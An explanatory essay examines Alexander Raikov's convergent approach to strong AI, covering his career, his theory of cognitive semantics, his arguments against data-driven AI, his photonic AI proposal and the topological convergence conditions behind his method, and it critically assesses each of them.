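# Alexander Raikov's convergent approach to strong artificial intelligence

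## Who is Alexander Raikov, and what does he mean by strong AI?

Alexander (Aleksandr) Raikov is a Russian researcher in control systems and decision support, now chief scientist of the Jinan Institute of Supercomputing Technology in China. For most of his career he has studied how a group of people with vague and partly conflicting aims can agree on a plan quickly. That work grew into a theory of strong artificial intelligence, by which he means AI that understands the meaning of what it processes. In his view, data, logic and neural networks are not enough to produce such a system, and human experts have to work as part of it. His method, the convergent approach, structures joint reasoning by people and machines so that it moves steadily towards a goal.

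### An engineer in government

Raikov earned his degree in radio physics and electronics from the Moscow Power Engineering Institute in 1974. Radio physics is the study of waves, fields and signals, and he later used its vocabulary to describe thought. Until 1993 he developed automated control systems for the government at the research institute Voskhod. *Alexander Raikov*, his staff page at HSE University, which he joined in 2004, lists two dissertations from his Voskhod years. The first (1982) was on automatically classifying special-purpose documents, and the second (1993), for the higher Russian doctorate, was on automating office work in public authorities.

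In the 1990s he joined the Russian President's administration, where he headed the Information-Analytical Department and coordinated the President's Situation Centre. Biographies disagree about the dates. HSE University gives 1993–1999 for both posts, as do the publisher MDPI's *Author Biographies* page and the author note in *Human-Machine Duality*, a 2022 paper by Raikov and the Italian engineer Massimiliano Pirani. These three biographies share most of their wording, so they probably come from one text. A wiki user's draft, *User:Packtrif/Alexander Raikov*, dates the department post from 1992 and the Situation Centre post from 1996, but cites no source for either date. The safer start date for the department is 1993. The later date for the Situation Centre may well be right, since the standard biography gives one pair of years for both jobs.

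A situation centre is a staffed room equipped to help leaders make joint decisions using data and models. Slides from 2015 by Raikov, Ermakov, Klimenko and colleagues show Russian centres for the President, the Government and the Security Council, as well as for state bodies, local authorities and companies. The smallest version needs a table for the executive and the group, a moderator, keyboards, microphones, an electronic whiteboard, a projector and screen, cameras and recording equipment.

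Raikov left the administration in 1999. From 2000 to 2021 he was general director of NSA Ltd, while also holding a senior research post at the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow. The standard biography credits him and his team with about 60 projects since 1999, for clients including the presidential administration, several ministries, the city of Moscow and Kazakhstan. Packtrif puts the number at about 100. He was therefore applying the method for clients in the same years that he published the theory behind it.

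The move to China is harder to date. In March 2021 the Institute of the Information Society's *Springer publishes a book by Alexander Raikov on the cognitive semantics* listed only Moscow posts for him, as did the author note of May 2022. In lecture slides from later that year, Raikov (2022) listed the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan alongside his Moscow institutions, so the connection had begun by the end of 2022 and overlapped with his Russian jobs. He received the Chinese Government Friendship Award, a prize for foreigners, in 2024, and by March 2026 Raikov (2026) listed only the Jinan institute as his affiliation.

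### How a problem about meetings became a theory of AI

*Convergent Cognitype for Speeding-up the Strategic Conversation*, a 2008 conference paper, is the clearest statement of where Raikov started. He argued that some markets had become too fast and erratic for the usual planning tools, and that organisations no longer had time to hire consultants or keep a planning division. He wrote that a group of insiders, normally 5 to 35 people, could write their own strategy in one to three days if someone specified the process strictly. They would first settle the main goal, then a tree of narrower targets, and then identify the threats, opportunities, strengths and weaknesses. Next they would work out how these factors affect one another, rank the problems, and draw up a plan. Their answers could be as short as five to seven words.

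Raikov would not let the group settle matters by majority vote, because people who lose a vote go back to work with no wish to carry out the decision. He wanted every member to leave the meeting satisfied. A group also has to establish what it wants to improve, what it controls and what counts as external to it. In Raikov's experience, this step took about 10% of the schedule at a large corporation and up to 25% in a government body.

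So far this is management advice. The step towards AI came from the way he wrote the problem down:

x = A⁻¹y_δ

Here y_δ is the goal, which the group can describe only roughly (he calls it a "dream"), x is the resources, and A⁻¹ is whatever method leads back from the goal to the resources. Finding the causes that would produce a wanted result is an inverse problem, whereas ordinary forecasting predicts results from what people do. Inverse problems are often ill-posed, meaning they may have no solution, several solutions, or a solution that jumps when the data change slightly. A planning meeting has all three problems; for example, one new remark halfway through can change everyone's targets.

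Mathematicians stabilize ill-posed problems by adding information from outside the data. Raikov wrote that in a meeting, this information has to come from the participants. When emotions steer the discussion and nobody can measure the distance between two concepts, he argued, instability "can be avoided only by human wisdom". His whole theory depends on this idea, which predates his claims about strong AI. If a formal procedure cannot reach a stable answer without something that only people supply, then a computer running the same procedure cannot either, so people have to be part of the system. His convergence conditions, a set of mathematical requirements on the discussion, address how far structure can help them.

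Raikov also observed in the 2008 paper that people show their wishes in a continuous flow of feelings, expressions and gestures but state them in separate words. He has since turned this contrast between the continuous and the discrete into an objection to digital computing in general.

Later publications gradually extended the method to wider settings. A 245-page Russian book from 2009, whose title translates as *Convergent Management and Decision Support*, covered the method. Raikov (2010), in *Distributed expert evaluation for decision support*, combined situation centres with procedures for consulting experts remotely. He developed this with Gubanov, Korgin and Novikov into a Russian book on networked expertise and then into *E-Expertise: Modern Collective Intelligence* (2014). Raikov's slides from about 2012 show the networked procedure as a chain of steps. An organiser splits a request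 into sub-questions, picks experts from a register, sends them the questions and collects their replies. Moderators then model and compare scenarios, and write a note for whoever made the request.

*Convergent decision support system with genetic algorithms and cognitive simulation* (2013), which Raikov wrote with S. A. Panfilov, describes a system that automates more of the work. The cognitive simulation uses a map of the factors in a situation and how strongly they influence one another. The genetic algorithm searches that map by mixing and mutating candidate plans and keeping the better ones.

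By 2017, Raikov's work had expanded beyond a way to run meetings. His list of research directions that year began with an AI built on the semantics of thought, which he said rules out any kind of formalisation, and ended with an analogue optical computer (Raikov, 2017). *Cognitive Semantics of Artificial Intelligence* (Raikov, 2021), a 128-page book with 24 chapters, set out the theory for English readers. While in Jinan, he has also published a book on photonic AI, his proposed hardware that processes continuous light signals instead of digits, and a paper with Pirani and others on using the convergence conditions to explain the output of large language models.

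Raikov is still working on the problem he began with. He lists vague descriptions and participants with different goals among the difficulties of strategic planning for BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. He described the same difficulties in 2008, when the participants were department heads rather than states.

### Weak, narrow, general, strong and hybrid AI

Raikov and Pirani give the fullest set of definitions. Weak and narrow AI process symbols, or the numerical patterns inside a neural network, without any understanding of their own. They do not separate the two terms sharply, but they use "weak" for the missing understanding and "narrow" for the limited range of tasks. A narrow system solves a specific task, such as playing Go, forecasting the weather or making a medical diagnosis, possibly much better than a person would. General AI, or AGI, handles multiple tasks of different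 kinds at an acceptable level. Strong AI processes symbols too, but it must also have "authentic understanding" of what it does.

Raikov and Pirani take the contrast between weak and strong AI from a 2019 working draft of an international standard on AI terminology. Hybrid AI matters more to Raikov's own argument. They use I. Perko's definition of a hybrid system, in which the human stops being an observer and becomes "a cognitive part of the system". For example, a doctor who accepts or rejects a program's diagnosis is an observer, but if the doctor's hunches steer the reasoning while it is still going on, the system is hybrid.

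These definitions treat range and understanding separately, so a machine could improve greatly in one without improving in the other. In their 2022 paper, Raikov and Pirani wrote that AI offered only bespoke solutions, "still far from AGI or Strong AI targets". A single language model now writes software, translates, and answers questions in medicine and law, which meets their wording for AGI or comes very close. This doesn't refute their claim about strong AI, which they define by understanding.

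Two years earlier, Raikov had used the words differently. His Russian paper *Слабый vs Сильный искусственный интеллект* ("Weak vs Strong Artificial Intelligence"; Raikov, 2020) contrasted traditional, weak AI with "strong artificial intelligence, or artificial general intelligence", which he treated as synonyms. He described strong AI as "a kind of opposite to AI" rather than a later stage in the evolution of ordinary AI, and said it belongs to an informal space of experience where events need not have causes. The tools he named for it were inverse problems on topologies (spaces that record which things lie near one another without measuring how far apart they are) and analogies from quantum physics, optics and relativity.

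He also wrote that AGI is tens of orders of magnitude more powerful than ordinary AI, though he gives no unit for this figure in the abstract. He said that releasing this power takes a special integration of the two kinds of AI and the direct inclusion of people, and that elements of AGI were already speeding up collective creative work many times over. This last claim makes more sense if it refers to a structured group of experts supported by software, which his projects had been using for years, than if it refers to a machine.

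Raikov reversed his position in 2022. He and Pirani say that people "wrongly" treat AGI, artificial superintelligence and strong AI as synonyms, and they do not mention that Raikov had recently equated two of the three. Pirani's part in the paper may explain some of the change. In his half of the argument, he builds up from simple software agents and needs a name for broad ability that falls short of understanding. The paper uses AGI for this, placing weak, narrow and general AI on one side of a boundary and strong AI on the other. The usage is inconsistent, though, and elsewhere the paper treats "Strong AI and AGI" as a single aim. In his own lecture that year, Raikov put strong AI and AGI on separate slides.

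A machine that could do almost any task but understood nothing would not count as AGI in the 2020 usage, but would count as weak AGI in the 2022 usage. The meaning of Raikov's statements about what AGI needs therefore depends on their date. He still doesn't expect ordinary AI to develop smoothly into strong AI, and he still wants people inside the system. Raikov and Pirani call hybrid AI the pragmatic path to strong AI.

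If the people in a hybrid system supply the understanding, neither version makes clear whether the AI has become strong or the people have acquired a better tool. Raikov tends to attribute the intelligence to the whole system, including the people, which makes the question matter somewhat less. But a reader who expects "strong AI" to describe a machine will see this as a large concession.

### Two kinds of meaning

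Raikov distinguishes strong AI from weak AI by what it would understand, and his account depends on dividing the meaning of a model into two parts. Suppose a city plans to close a shopping street to cars. Everyone at the meeting has the same map, traffic counts, budget and bus timetable, and nobody disputes them. The shopkeeper thinks about losing customers. A mother thinks about her child walking to school, and the deputy mayor thinks about a promise made before the election. A man who has lived there for fifty years feels that somebody is taking the street away from him, and he may not say so, or may not be able to.

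The map, the counts and the timetable express the plan's denotative semantics, the part of its meaning that people can write down as links to things, terms and data. Its cognitive semantics is what each participant feels and intends. Raikov and Pirani consider large data sets entirely denotative, because data consist of signs. Data may contain numerical traces of people's thoughts, but the thoughts themselves remain inaccessible. For example, the deputy mayor would not learn why the old man objects by collecting more traffic counts.

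The distinction appears in Raikov's work before the 2022 paper. His slides from about 2012 already contain the triangle of sign, thing and concept familiar from the theory of meaning, next to a scale that runs from distrust through boycott and suspicion up to trust. In 2017 he spoke of "significative" semantics, with "cognitive" as a gloss. The distinction also reflects his years in administration. Raikov and Pirani note that participants often do not say plainly what they think, that they have their own interests to promote, and that upper and lower levels of management use different languages. No formal chain of translation connects those levels. A system that works only with what people have written down will miss much of what decides whether they agree.

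Raikov holds that nobody can fully formalise cognitive semantics with any signs or symbols, so a computer can deal with it only indirectly. The abstract of *Cognitive Semantics of Artificial Intelligence* lists possible indirect approaches, including electromagnetic waves, quantum fields, chaos control and category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies relations between objects without looking inside them. In practice, Raikov and Pirani rely on the humans in a hybrid system to build cognitive semantics under convergent rules. They say that the decision-making process can then verify the result.

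This kind of verification is awkward because it shows only that a group following the rules can reach agreement. The group may have understood the old man's objection or just worn him down, and the minutes would look much the same.

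## Why does he think data-driven AI cannot become strong AI?

Raikov makes several arguments against data-driven AI, which vary greatly in quality. Some imply that machines will fail at particular tasks, so anyone can check them against what machines now do. Others are about felt meaning and can't be settled by test scores, and he rarely says which kind of argument he is making.

### Signs, and what a person brings to them

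The first argument follows from his theory of meaning. Raikov and Pirani reason that if data are only signs, a model built on them has only denotative semantics. In the chapter *Formalized Semantics*, Raikov (2021) adds that the formalised objects people produce by thinking are usually discrete. A trained model would then contain the products of thinking but not the thinking process.

Raikov's argument is weakest where it infers the model's limits from the nature of its data. A letter of condolence also consists of signs, yet people find grief in it. Whether a machine could do the same depends on what happens inside it, and the make-up of its training data doesn't settle that. Raikov could answer that the reader has lost someone and brings that loss to the letter. I think that is a better argument, but it relies more on bodies and experience than on signs.

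O. P. Kuznetsov, of the same Moscow institute where Raikov worked, has developed that version. He also writes about "cognitive semantics", but he takes the term from the linguist George Lakoff. Kuznetsov's *Cognitive semantics and artificial intelligence* (2012) starts from Lakoff's thesis that how people think depends on their senses and on their physical and social experience. His related paper, *О возможности организации знаний на основе когнитивной семантики* ("On the possibility of organising knowledge on the basis of cognitive semantics"), gives the example of containers. If a coin is in a purse and the purse is in a bag, the coin is in the bag. People know this from handling things, and on Lakoff's account formal logic develops from such patterns.

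Kuznetsov (2024), in *О машинном обучении, мифах о сильном искусственном интеллекте* ("On machine learning and myths about strong AI"), defines understanding as interpretation in terms of a person's picture of the world. The brain, together with the body, builds this picture from experience. Meanings form before concepts and rest on biological and social goals. The old man in the street-closure example understands the plan through his fifty years of walking there and his wish to continue.

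Kuznetsov agrees with Raikov that machine learning does not lead to strong AI. But Kuznetsov's account needs no new physics, and he proposes formalising parts of it, including human categories and fast reasoning with mental images. An engineer could try to build a machine with a body, needs and a history and see what it could do, but there is no comparable experiment for Raikov's claim that no signs can ever fully capture cognitive semantics.

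### Correlation, causes and an imaginary chatbot

Raikov and Pirani also argue that narrow AI cannot infer causation from correlation. In their example, the number of storks arriving each spring correlates well with the number of babies born, though storks do not bring babies. They take the general point from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation.

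Pearl's point is sound, because several causal diagrams can fit the same observations equally well, and choosing between them takes either an experiment or an assumption from outside the data. (Raikov and Pirani also repeat a claim that 100% correlation is a mark of causation. This is wrong, because smoking causes lung cancer and most smokers never get it.) But the limit also applies to people who only observe, and a machine that can run experiments, or read reports of other people's, has more evidence than observation alone provides. Raikov, Giretti, Pirani and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating human–computer interaction through convergent conditions for LLM explanation*, themselves cite work on trained models that choose informative interventions and draw causal conclusions.

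The same paper describes a thought experiment in which a language model product called AIxyzChat faces a causal problem: how to keep its own buyers and subscribers satisfied. It can search the web, write new software features for itself and publish advertisements. To choose among these actions, it draws a causal loop diagram, which maps how factors increase or decrease one another. Reinforcing loops in the diagram amplify a change, and balancing loops dampen it.

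Two nodes in the diagram have effects that the AI can measure but no definition that it can give. One slows the production of new features. The other grows out of users' requests for more features, and lowers both their satisfaction and the efficiency of production. The authors call these nodes eigenforms, meaning stable patterns that an agent keeps meeting as it probes its surroundings, and write

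Kb = λb

where K is the act of probing, b is the state of the thing probed and λ is a number. Probing changes b only by a scale factor, so the agent can treat b as real without knowing what it is.

AIxyzChat then turns the diagram into equations and simulates 100 days under three policies: doing nothing, intervening partly and intervening fully. The number of buyers is unlikely to grow if AIxyzChat does nothing. It does grow when AIxyzChat takes full part in writing features, though the timing needs care. The authors conclude that a language model could improve the situation only after obtaining a suitable causal model, and that it should ask a human for help when it meets an undefined node. In a companion diagram, humans meet undefined nodes and ask the AI for help.

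Nobody ran a language model, so there are no errors to report. The equations in the example were written by hand and the AI that discovers them is imagined, so the result follows from the assumptions. The example illustrates a way of working but is not evidence of what language models can or cannot do. It is also in tension with Raikov's larger theory. The undefined nodes stand for what nobody can formalise, yet the imagined machine gives them numbers and plans around them, much as a statistician handles an unmeasured variable. If that is good enough to run the business, the machine can do so without cognitive semantics.

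### Uncaused decisions, atoms and entanglement

Raikov and Pirani call "uncaused effects in human consciousness" the hardest problem for current AI. They say people can make appropriate decisions that have no cause. They also list dark matter, chaotic thoughts and quantum non-locality among the things that cannot be explained causally.

The list mixes different kinds of things. Chaotic systems can be fully deterministic and still be hard to predict, because tiny differences grow. Physicists don't know what dark matter is, but that doesn't mean it has no cause. A person who can't explain a good choice may still have had a reason for it, such as twenty years of experience. If the choice really had no cause, it is hard to see why it would be appropriate more often than chance. Genuine randomness wouldn't separate people from machines anyway, since engineers can already buy quantum random number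 generators.

This argument rests on a physical picture of the mind. Raikov and Pirani count about 10¹¹ neurons and 10²⁶ atoms in the brain. The 2024 paper gives a matching figure of 10¹⁵ atoms per neuron, and adds 10⁵⁰ connections between the atoms of body and brain. In this picture, fields act on these atoms, and outside atoms may be entangled with them. In the chapter *Cosmomicrophysical Thinking*, Raikov (2021) concludes that thinking depends on cosmic and quantum fields because neurons consist of atoms.

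The counts are reasonable as orders of magnitude, but they don't measure thought. A litre of water also contains about 10²⁶ atoms. The relevant number is how many of the atoms' states affect what a neuron does next, and heat constantly shuffles those atoms while a person goes on thinking the same thing. Computer chips are also made of atoms, so if that is enough to tie thinking to the cosmos, a laptop has the same tie.

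Some of this is analogy, and harmless. Raikov and Pirani write that the collapse of a quantum state is "reminiscent of" a sudden insight, and that one can consider the wave aspect of thinking as a resonator. They suggest describing thought with the equations physicists use for waves, such as

∂²u/∂t² = c²∇²u

When the equation describes light or sound, u is a measurable quantity and c is the speed of the wave. The equation can't be right or wrong about thought until someone specifies what u represents. Quantum mathematics can also be useful for modelling thought even if thinking doesn't depend on quantum physics in the brain. Some psychologists, for example, use quantum probability to model judgements that break the rules of classical probability, and Raikov and Pirani cite such work.

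Other statements are claims about the world. Raikov and Pirani say that not all of a person's thinking happens locally in the brain and body, because particles in neurons "randomly communicate with particles of distant surroundings", and that this may underlie insight. In the chapter *Entanglement of Thought*, Raikov (2021) hopes that collapse and entanglement will let the cognitive semantics of AI models include "non-local aspects of mind". These claims depend on entanglement carrying something from one place to another.

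Entanglement can't be used to send a message. Suppose two people each hold one particle of an entangled pair, prepared so that their measurements always come out opposite. Each person sees up or down at random, with equal probability. Nothing the first person does to her particle changes those odds for the second, and they discover the pattern only when they compare results by ordinary means. This is the no-communication theorem. Formally, if ρ_AB is the shared state, then ρ_B = Tr_A(ρ_AB) determines everything the second person can observe alone, and no operation on the first particle changes ρ_B.

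In 2022 Raikov and Pirani wrote that one participant does not transmit information to the other, which is broadly right, although they had made a remark about distant communication earlier in the same paper. Two years later Raikov, Giretti and colleagues wrote that changing one particle instantly changes the other, that this violates relativity, and that "the causal relationship moves faster than the speed of light". They then hedged by asking whether this counts as actual causality, which philosophers do debate. But the claim about relativity is wrong, because no signal passes between the particles. Raikov's non-local mind would need this later version to be true.

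Another problem is that warm, wet surroundings destroy delicate quantum states very quickly, a process called decoherence. In *Importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that superpositions in the brain would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. Neurons work over roughly 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ seconds, which is at least ten orders of magnitude longer. Supporters of quantum theories of mind have disputed his assumptions and calculated much longer times for certain structures inside cells. The 2024 paper lists decoherence among the effects that might accompany its proposed holographic memory, but does not estimate how long a useful state would survive in a brain.

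In the chapter *Quantum Semantics*, Raikov (2021) goes further and describes models that would duplicate an object completely, as its "atomic twin". Quantum mechanics forbids perfectly copying an unknown quantum state, so an exact twin is impossible. A looser twin might be possible, but its builder would have to decide which details matter, as in ordinary modelling.

### Can a text predictor create anything?

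Raikov objects to language models in particular because they are autoregressive. They produce text one small piece at a time, each piece depending on the text before it, and they learn from what people have already written. Raikov, Giretti and colleagues count this among the technology's limits. In his March slides, Raikov (2026) lists "regressive inference" as a challenge that calls for creativity, alongside the lack of "gut feeling".

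The fact that models write one piece at a time only weakly supports the objection, because mathematicians also write proofs one symbol at a time. A model can draft an argument, find the error and start again. Developers also reward models for correct answers during training, which teaches them to do more than imitate old text.

Mathematical results from 2025 are much harder to reconcile with Raikov's argument. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose programs, other software scores them, and the models rework the best ones. The system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. It also found an arrangement in 11 dimensions in which 593 spheres touch a central one of the same size, one more than the previous record, so the models could not have copied it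 from earlier text. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

Language models are creative if creativity means producing ideas that are new, correct and useful. In a small example from Raikov's own work, language models used with his convergent approach helped find "comparatively new ways" to make optical materials from proteins, according to the 2024 paper.

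He could still make a narrower claim, that success in mathematics tells us less about the problems he studies, which have vague goals and require a group to work out what it wants. People had posed the mathematical problems, everyone agreed on what would count as solving them, and a program or a human marker could check the answers. But creativity alone would not resolve problems with vague goals. If a machine proposed an excellent goal for a city, the residents would still have to decide whether they shared it.

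Some of the evidence behind Kuznetsov's version of the argument is also out of date. He endorses the American writer Erik Larson's view that machine learning only generalises from past examples, whereas people guess at causes and know which guesses are worth checking. Larson's evidence included Winograd schemas, short questions that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems scored no more than 62% when he wrote, but language models have since passed 90%. Kuznetsov grants that language models are far more capable than earlier systems, but applies the same criticism to them because they too learn statistically.

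So the claims about causes and creativity concern performance. The 2024 paper's objection that language models could process only about 10,000 tokens (pieces of text) at once also concerns performance, and current models exceed that figure many times over. "Gut feeling" is ambiguous. It could mean quick, accurate judgement without stated reasons, which Go programs have had for a decade, or it could mean something felt, in which case success in mathematics has no bearing on it.

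On that second reading, Raikov is taking sides in an open dispute about consciousness. Raikov, Giretti and colleagues set out both positions in their 2024 paper. Albantakis and Tononi tie consciousness to the causal structure of the physical hardware, which would rule it out in ordinary digital computers whatever program they ran. Butlin and colleagues work from the view that the right functional organisation is enough. Raikov, Giretti and colleagues lean towards a lasting difference between natural and artificial minds, but their causal diagrams add no evidence for one.

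### Cutting up a continuous signal

In the last argument, Raikov says that nature is continuous, while a digital computer has to sample a signal before it can use it. He has done more to turn this argument into engineering than any of the others. In *Architecture of full-analogue photonic AI for non-standard problem solving*, Raikov (2026) bases the argument on the sampling theorem, which he learned from Vladimir Kotelnikov, one of its discoverers. If a signal contains no frequency above ν_max, samples taken at a rate above 2ν_max are enough to rebuild it exactly.

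Real signals rarely meet the condition, and Raikov describes several sources of error. Frequencies that are too high appear as false low ones, so engineers filter them out before sampling and lose the information they carried. Rounding each sample to a finite number of bits adds noise. Errors also arise because each sample takes a moment to capture and the clock that triggers it is never perfectly regular. Rebuilding the signal distorts it a little more.

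All of this is correct, but analogue devices have limits of their own. Any physical channel responds to a limited band of frequencies and adds noise, and Shannon's formula

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

gives the most information it can carry, where B is the bandwidth and S/N the ratio of signal to noise. A channel with a bandwidth of 1,000 hertz and a ratio of 1,000 carries about 10,000 bits per second. A digital system that samples fast and finely enough can keep all of that. Nerve impulses last about a millisecond, far slower than ordinary electronics can sample, so this is a poor reason to think that computers must miss what brains do.

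Raikov's case is stronger for very fast signals, which are the subject of the 2026 paper, a thought experiment about detecting cosmic strings (hypothetical defects left over from the early universe) and whether a photon could have internal structure. He asks for an AI that processes "an infinite signal spectrum". But his proposed memory records light, and he notes that the wavelength, about 500 to 600 nanometres for visible light, limits how small a stored image can be, so a hologram also cuts off fine detail. He also accepts that the analogue approach cannot get past the fundamental Planck limits.

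### Photonic AI

The machine he proposes would compute with light and store what it learned in holograms. It has three subsystems:

- The training set is a translucent plate for each class of object, such as stars, with one training image in each cell.
- For training, a widened and split laser beam reads every image on a plate at once. Optical parts combine them and send the result to a single point in the holographic memory, so each class gets its own point.
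- For recognition, light from a camera or telescope passes through a modulator and spreads across the memory. Detectors measure which cells respond most brightly, and these identify the class.

The mathematics rests on the Fourier transform ℱ, which breaks a signal or image into waves of different frequencies. Combining two images by the operation called convolution (⊗) takes a great deal of arithmetic, but their transforms simply multiply:

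ℱ[f ⊗ s] = ℱ[f] · ℱ[s]

Light can perform the transform as it passes through a lens. In his slides, Raikov contrasts this single optical operation with millions of digital ones. The advantage is real, and engineers have built optical pattern matchers that use this principle since the 1960s.

Optical Fourier transforms and convolutions are still far from strong AI. They are linear, and any chain of linear steps amounts to a single linear step. Neural networks get much of their power from the non-linear steps between layers, which many optical systems perform electronically. Raikov wants to replace the many layers with a single holographic plate. That could make a very fast image matcher, but he does not show how it would reason, write a proof or run a planning meeting. The design also isn't fully analogue, since a digital computer may steer the beams and read the detectors.

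It is also unclear how light would supply the missing meaning. The slides include a promise of "coverage of cognitive semantics", and the Institute of the Information Society writes in its notice of his 2024 book that photonic AI helps to take account of feelings and "the chaos of thoughts". But a continuous signal is not enough to produce feeling, since a record player also works with one and feels nothing. Even if continuity is necessary, Raikov would still have to say what else the device needs.

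In his slides, Raikov promises a gain of 5 to 6 orders of magnitude in supercomputing performance, but does not derive the figure. The gain of 7 to 9 orders promised in the architecture paper is in the range of high frequencies a system could detect, not in computing performance. The slides do contain one measured comparison of about the right size, for ACCEL, a chip from Tsinghua University that combines light and electronics. By Raikov's numbers, ACCEL has about 140,000 times the speed per watt of an Nvidia processor, but only about 29 times the speed. Even if the first ratio carried over to his machine, it would be a saving in energy. ACCEL is also somebody else's design, and Raikov objects to its several layers and multi-step training.

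Raikov describes an existing analogue optical computer that handles models with up to 4,096 weights and trains them on a separate digital system. Nikitski (2026), in *The Rise of Photonic and Neuromorphic Computing*, shows a fully integrated photonic chip that the company Akhetonics has tested. Samara University's *Optical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports analogue photonic systems that are faster and more energy-efficient than top graphics processors. Raikov also co-authored a 2026 paper on an optical chip for multiplying large matrices, which is closer to this mainstream work than his holographic machine is. These devices show that computing with light can be useful for some tasks, but not that the holographic machine would work.

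That machine is still a design, although he and three colleagues obtained a US patent on an image-recognition version in 2025. Raikov puts it at technology readiness level 2 to 3 out of 9, where level 2 is a formulated concept and level 3 an experimental proof of concept. Lasers, lenses and detectors are on the market, but a suitable rewritable holographic material is not, and reading the memory gradually degrades its contents. He estimates that an analogue plate could store at most about 100 face images per square millimetre, so a million faces would need a plate 10 centimetres square. He plans to spend two years on a pattern-recognition prototype and two and a half on a fully analogue version, and he is looking for funding.

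## What are the convergence conditions, and do they work?

Raikov's convergence conditions come from topology, the mathematics of nearness and continuity. He wants them to ensure that a group with a roughly stated goal can work back to a stable plan, and has turned them into rules for running a meeting. The theorem behind them is sound, but the case for applying it to meetings is much weaker.

### Working back from a goal

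To write out the inverse problem from Raikov's 2008 paper in the usual letters, let z be the actions, u the wanted result and A the process that leads from one to the other:

Az = u

The planner chooses u and has to find z.

Suppose a city divides money between two projects. The amounts, in millions, are x and y, and its goals require that

x + y = 2
x + 1.001y = 2.001

The only solution is x = 1, y = 1. Because the two equations are almost identical, changing 2.001 to 2.002 moves the solution to x = 0, y = 2. The first project then loses all its money over a difference that nobody at the meeting would notice.

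The standard remedy is Tikhonov regularisation, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov. Instead of solving the equations exactly, the planner looks for the x and y that minimise

(x + y − 2)² + (x + 1.001y − 2.001)² + 0.01(x² + y²)

The first two terms penalise missing the targets, and the third penalises large amounts. The answer is about (0.997, 0.998), and it stays the same to three decimal places when 2.001 becomes 2.002.

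This stability depends on the preference for small amounts and the weight of 0.01, which the planner chose and did not derive from the equations. If (0, 2) really was the right plan, the method would miss it. The participants who supply the outside information in Raikov's meetings can be wrong in the same way.

### The three conditions

Raikov (2020), in *Accelerating Decision-Making in Transport Emergency with Artificial Intelligence*, takes the conditions from a 1969 paper by V. K. Ivanov on ill-posed problems in topological spaces. Raikov and Pirani apply them to cognitive semantics. In the usual notation, with Z for the possible plans and U for the possible goals, they are:

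- Infinitely many elements, and maps with a closed graph. The graph of A is the set of pairs {(z, Az) : z ∈ Z}, and it must be closed in Z × U. Roughly, if a series of plans approaches z while their results approach u, then z must lead to u.
- Compactness. Whenever a collection of open sets covers Z, finitely many of them must be enough: Z ⊆ O₁ ∪ … ∪ Oₙ. (An open set contains, along with each of its points, everything close enough to that point.) The numbers from 0 to 1, with both ends included, are compact. The whole number line is not.
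- Hausdorff separation. Any two different points z₁ and z₂ must lie in open sets O₁ and O₂ that do not overlap: O₁ ∩ O₂ = ∅.

The conditions matter because of a textbook theorem. If A is a continuous one-to-one map from a compact space onto a Hausdorff space, its inverse A⁻¹ is continuous. This holds because a closed subset of a compact space is compact, a continuous map sends compact sets to compact sets, and compact sets in a Hausdorff space are closed. So A sends closed sets to closed sets, which means A⁻¹ is continuous. When Z is compact, it is enough for A to have a closed graph, even if A is not continuous.

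For a planner, a continuous inverse means that the plan stabilizes as the stated goal gets closer to the true goal.

Compactness matters because, without it, a continuous one-to-one map can have a discontinuous inverse. For example, suppose a ribbon that lacks its last point is wrapped once round a circle. Neighbouring points on the ribbon stay neighbours, and no two points land in the same place. But neighbouring points on either side of the join come from opposite ends of the ribbon, so the inverse is discontinuous.

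### What the theorem leaves out

The city's budget problem meets all three conditions. If x and y each range from 0 to 2, the resulting square has infinitely many points and is compact and Hausdorff, and the map is continuous and one-to-one. Its inverse is therefore continuous, but changing the goal by 0.001 still moved both amounts by a million. To keep each amount within 0.1, the city would have to state its second target to within 0.0001. Continuity guarantees that some degree of precision is enough, but it doesn't determine the speed of convergence or limit how much precision a group will need.

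Mathematicians call a problem like this ill-conditioned rather than ill-posed. In *Purposefulness of Thought*, Raikov (2021) equates inverse problems with ill-conditioned ones and proposes "special structural conditions" to solve them. His topological conditions don't fix ill-conditioning; regularisation does, but it requires a preference among solutions that comes from outside the problem.

The theorem also requires the map to be one-to-one and onto, but Raikov lists neither requirement. In planning, both usually fail. A city can often reach the same goal by several routes, and a goal that starts as a "dream" may be out of reach of every plan. In his paper, Raikov calls his conditions necessary "but not sufficient". Two years later, he and Pirani cited that paper when they wrote that the convergent approach creates "necessary and sufficient" conditions. The earlier claim is more accurate,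 but compactness isn't strictly necessary either. For example, doubling a number has a continuous inverse on the whole number line, which is not compact.

A larger gap is that nobody has shown that a group's thoughts form a space of this kind. Someone would first have to specify which thoughts count as near one another. Raikov and Pirani state that the axioms hold for cognitive semantics but do not define its open sets. Mathematicians can put a compact Hausdorff topology on any set, so the claim is informative only if thoughts that are near in the topology are also near for the people in the room. Raikov could reply that topology describes how thoughts are related without formalising their content. That is a fair description of topology, but someone still has to know the relations, such as whether the old man's objection in the street-closure example is close to the shopkeeper's worry.

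"Convergence" also shifts between two meanings. In the theorem, plans converge if statements of the goal converge. At a meeting, people converge if they come to agree, but it is uncertain whether their discussion will produce better and better statements of the goal, as the theorem requires.

Raikov has one concrete proposal for the closed-graph condition. In the 2020 paper he applies the Hadamard operator, a basic step in quantum computing, to counts of how often words occur in documents, using an ordinary computer to imitate the quantum step. He writes that this makes the mapping between sets of documents and words closed. For two counts a and b the operator gives

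(a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2

This is a linear map on a finite list of numbers, and every such map has a closed graph. Adding the counts would also satisfy the condition, so the quantum operator contributes nothing to it.

### Order and chaos

The three conditions belong to topology and the theory of inverse problems. None of them contains time, so they can't describe whether a discussion is calming down or falling apart. For that, Raikov borrows from control theory and thermodynamics. Raikov (2017) writes the stability condition as

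P·P′ + (S_int − S_exch)(S_int′ − S_exch′) < 0

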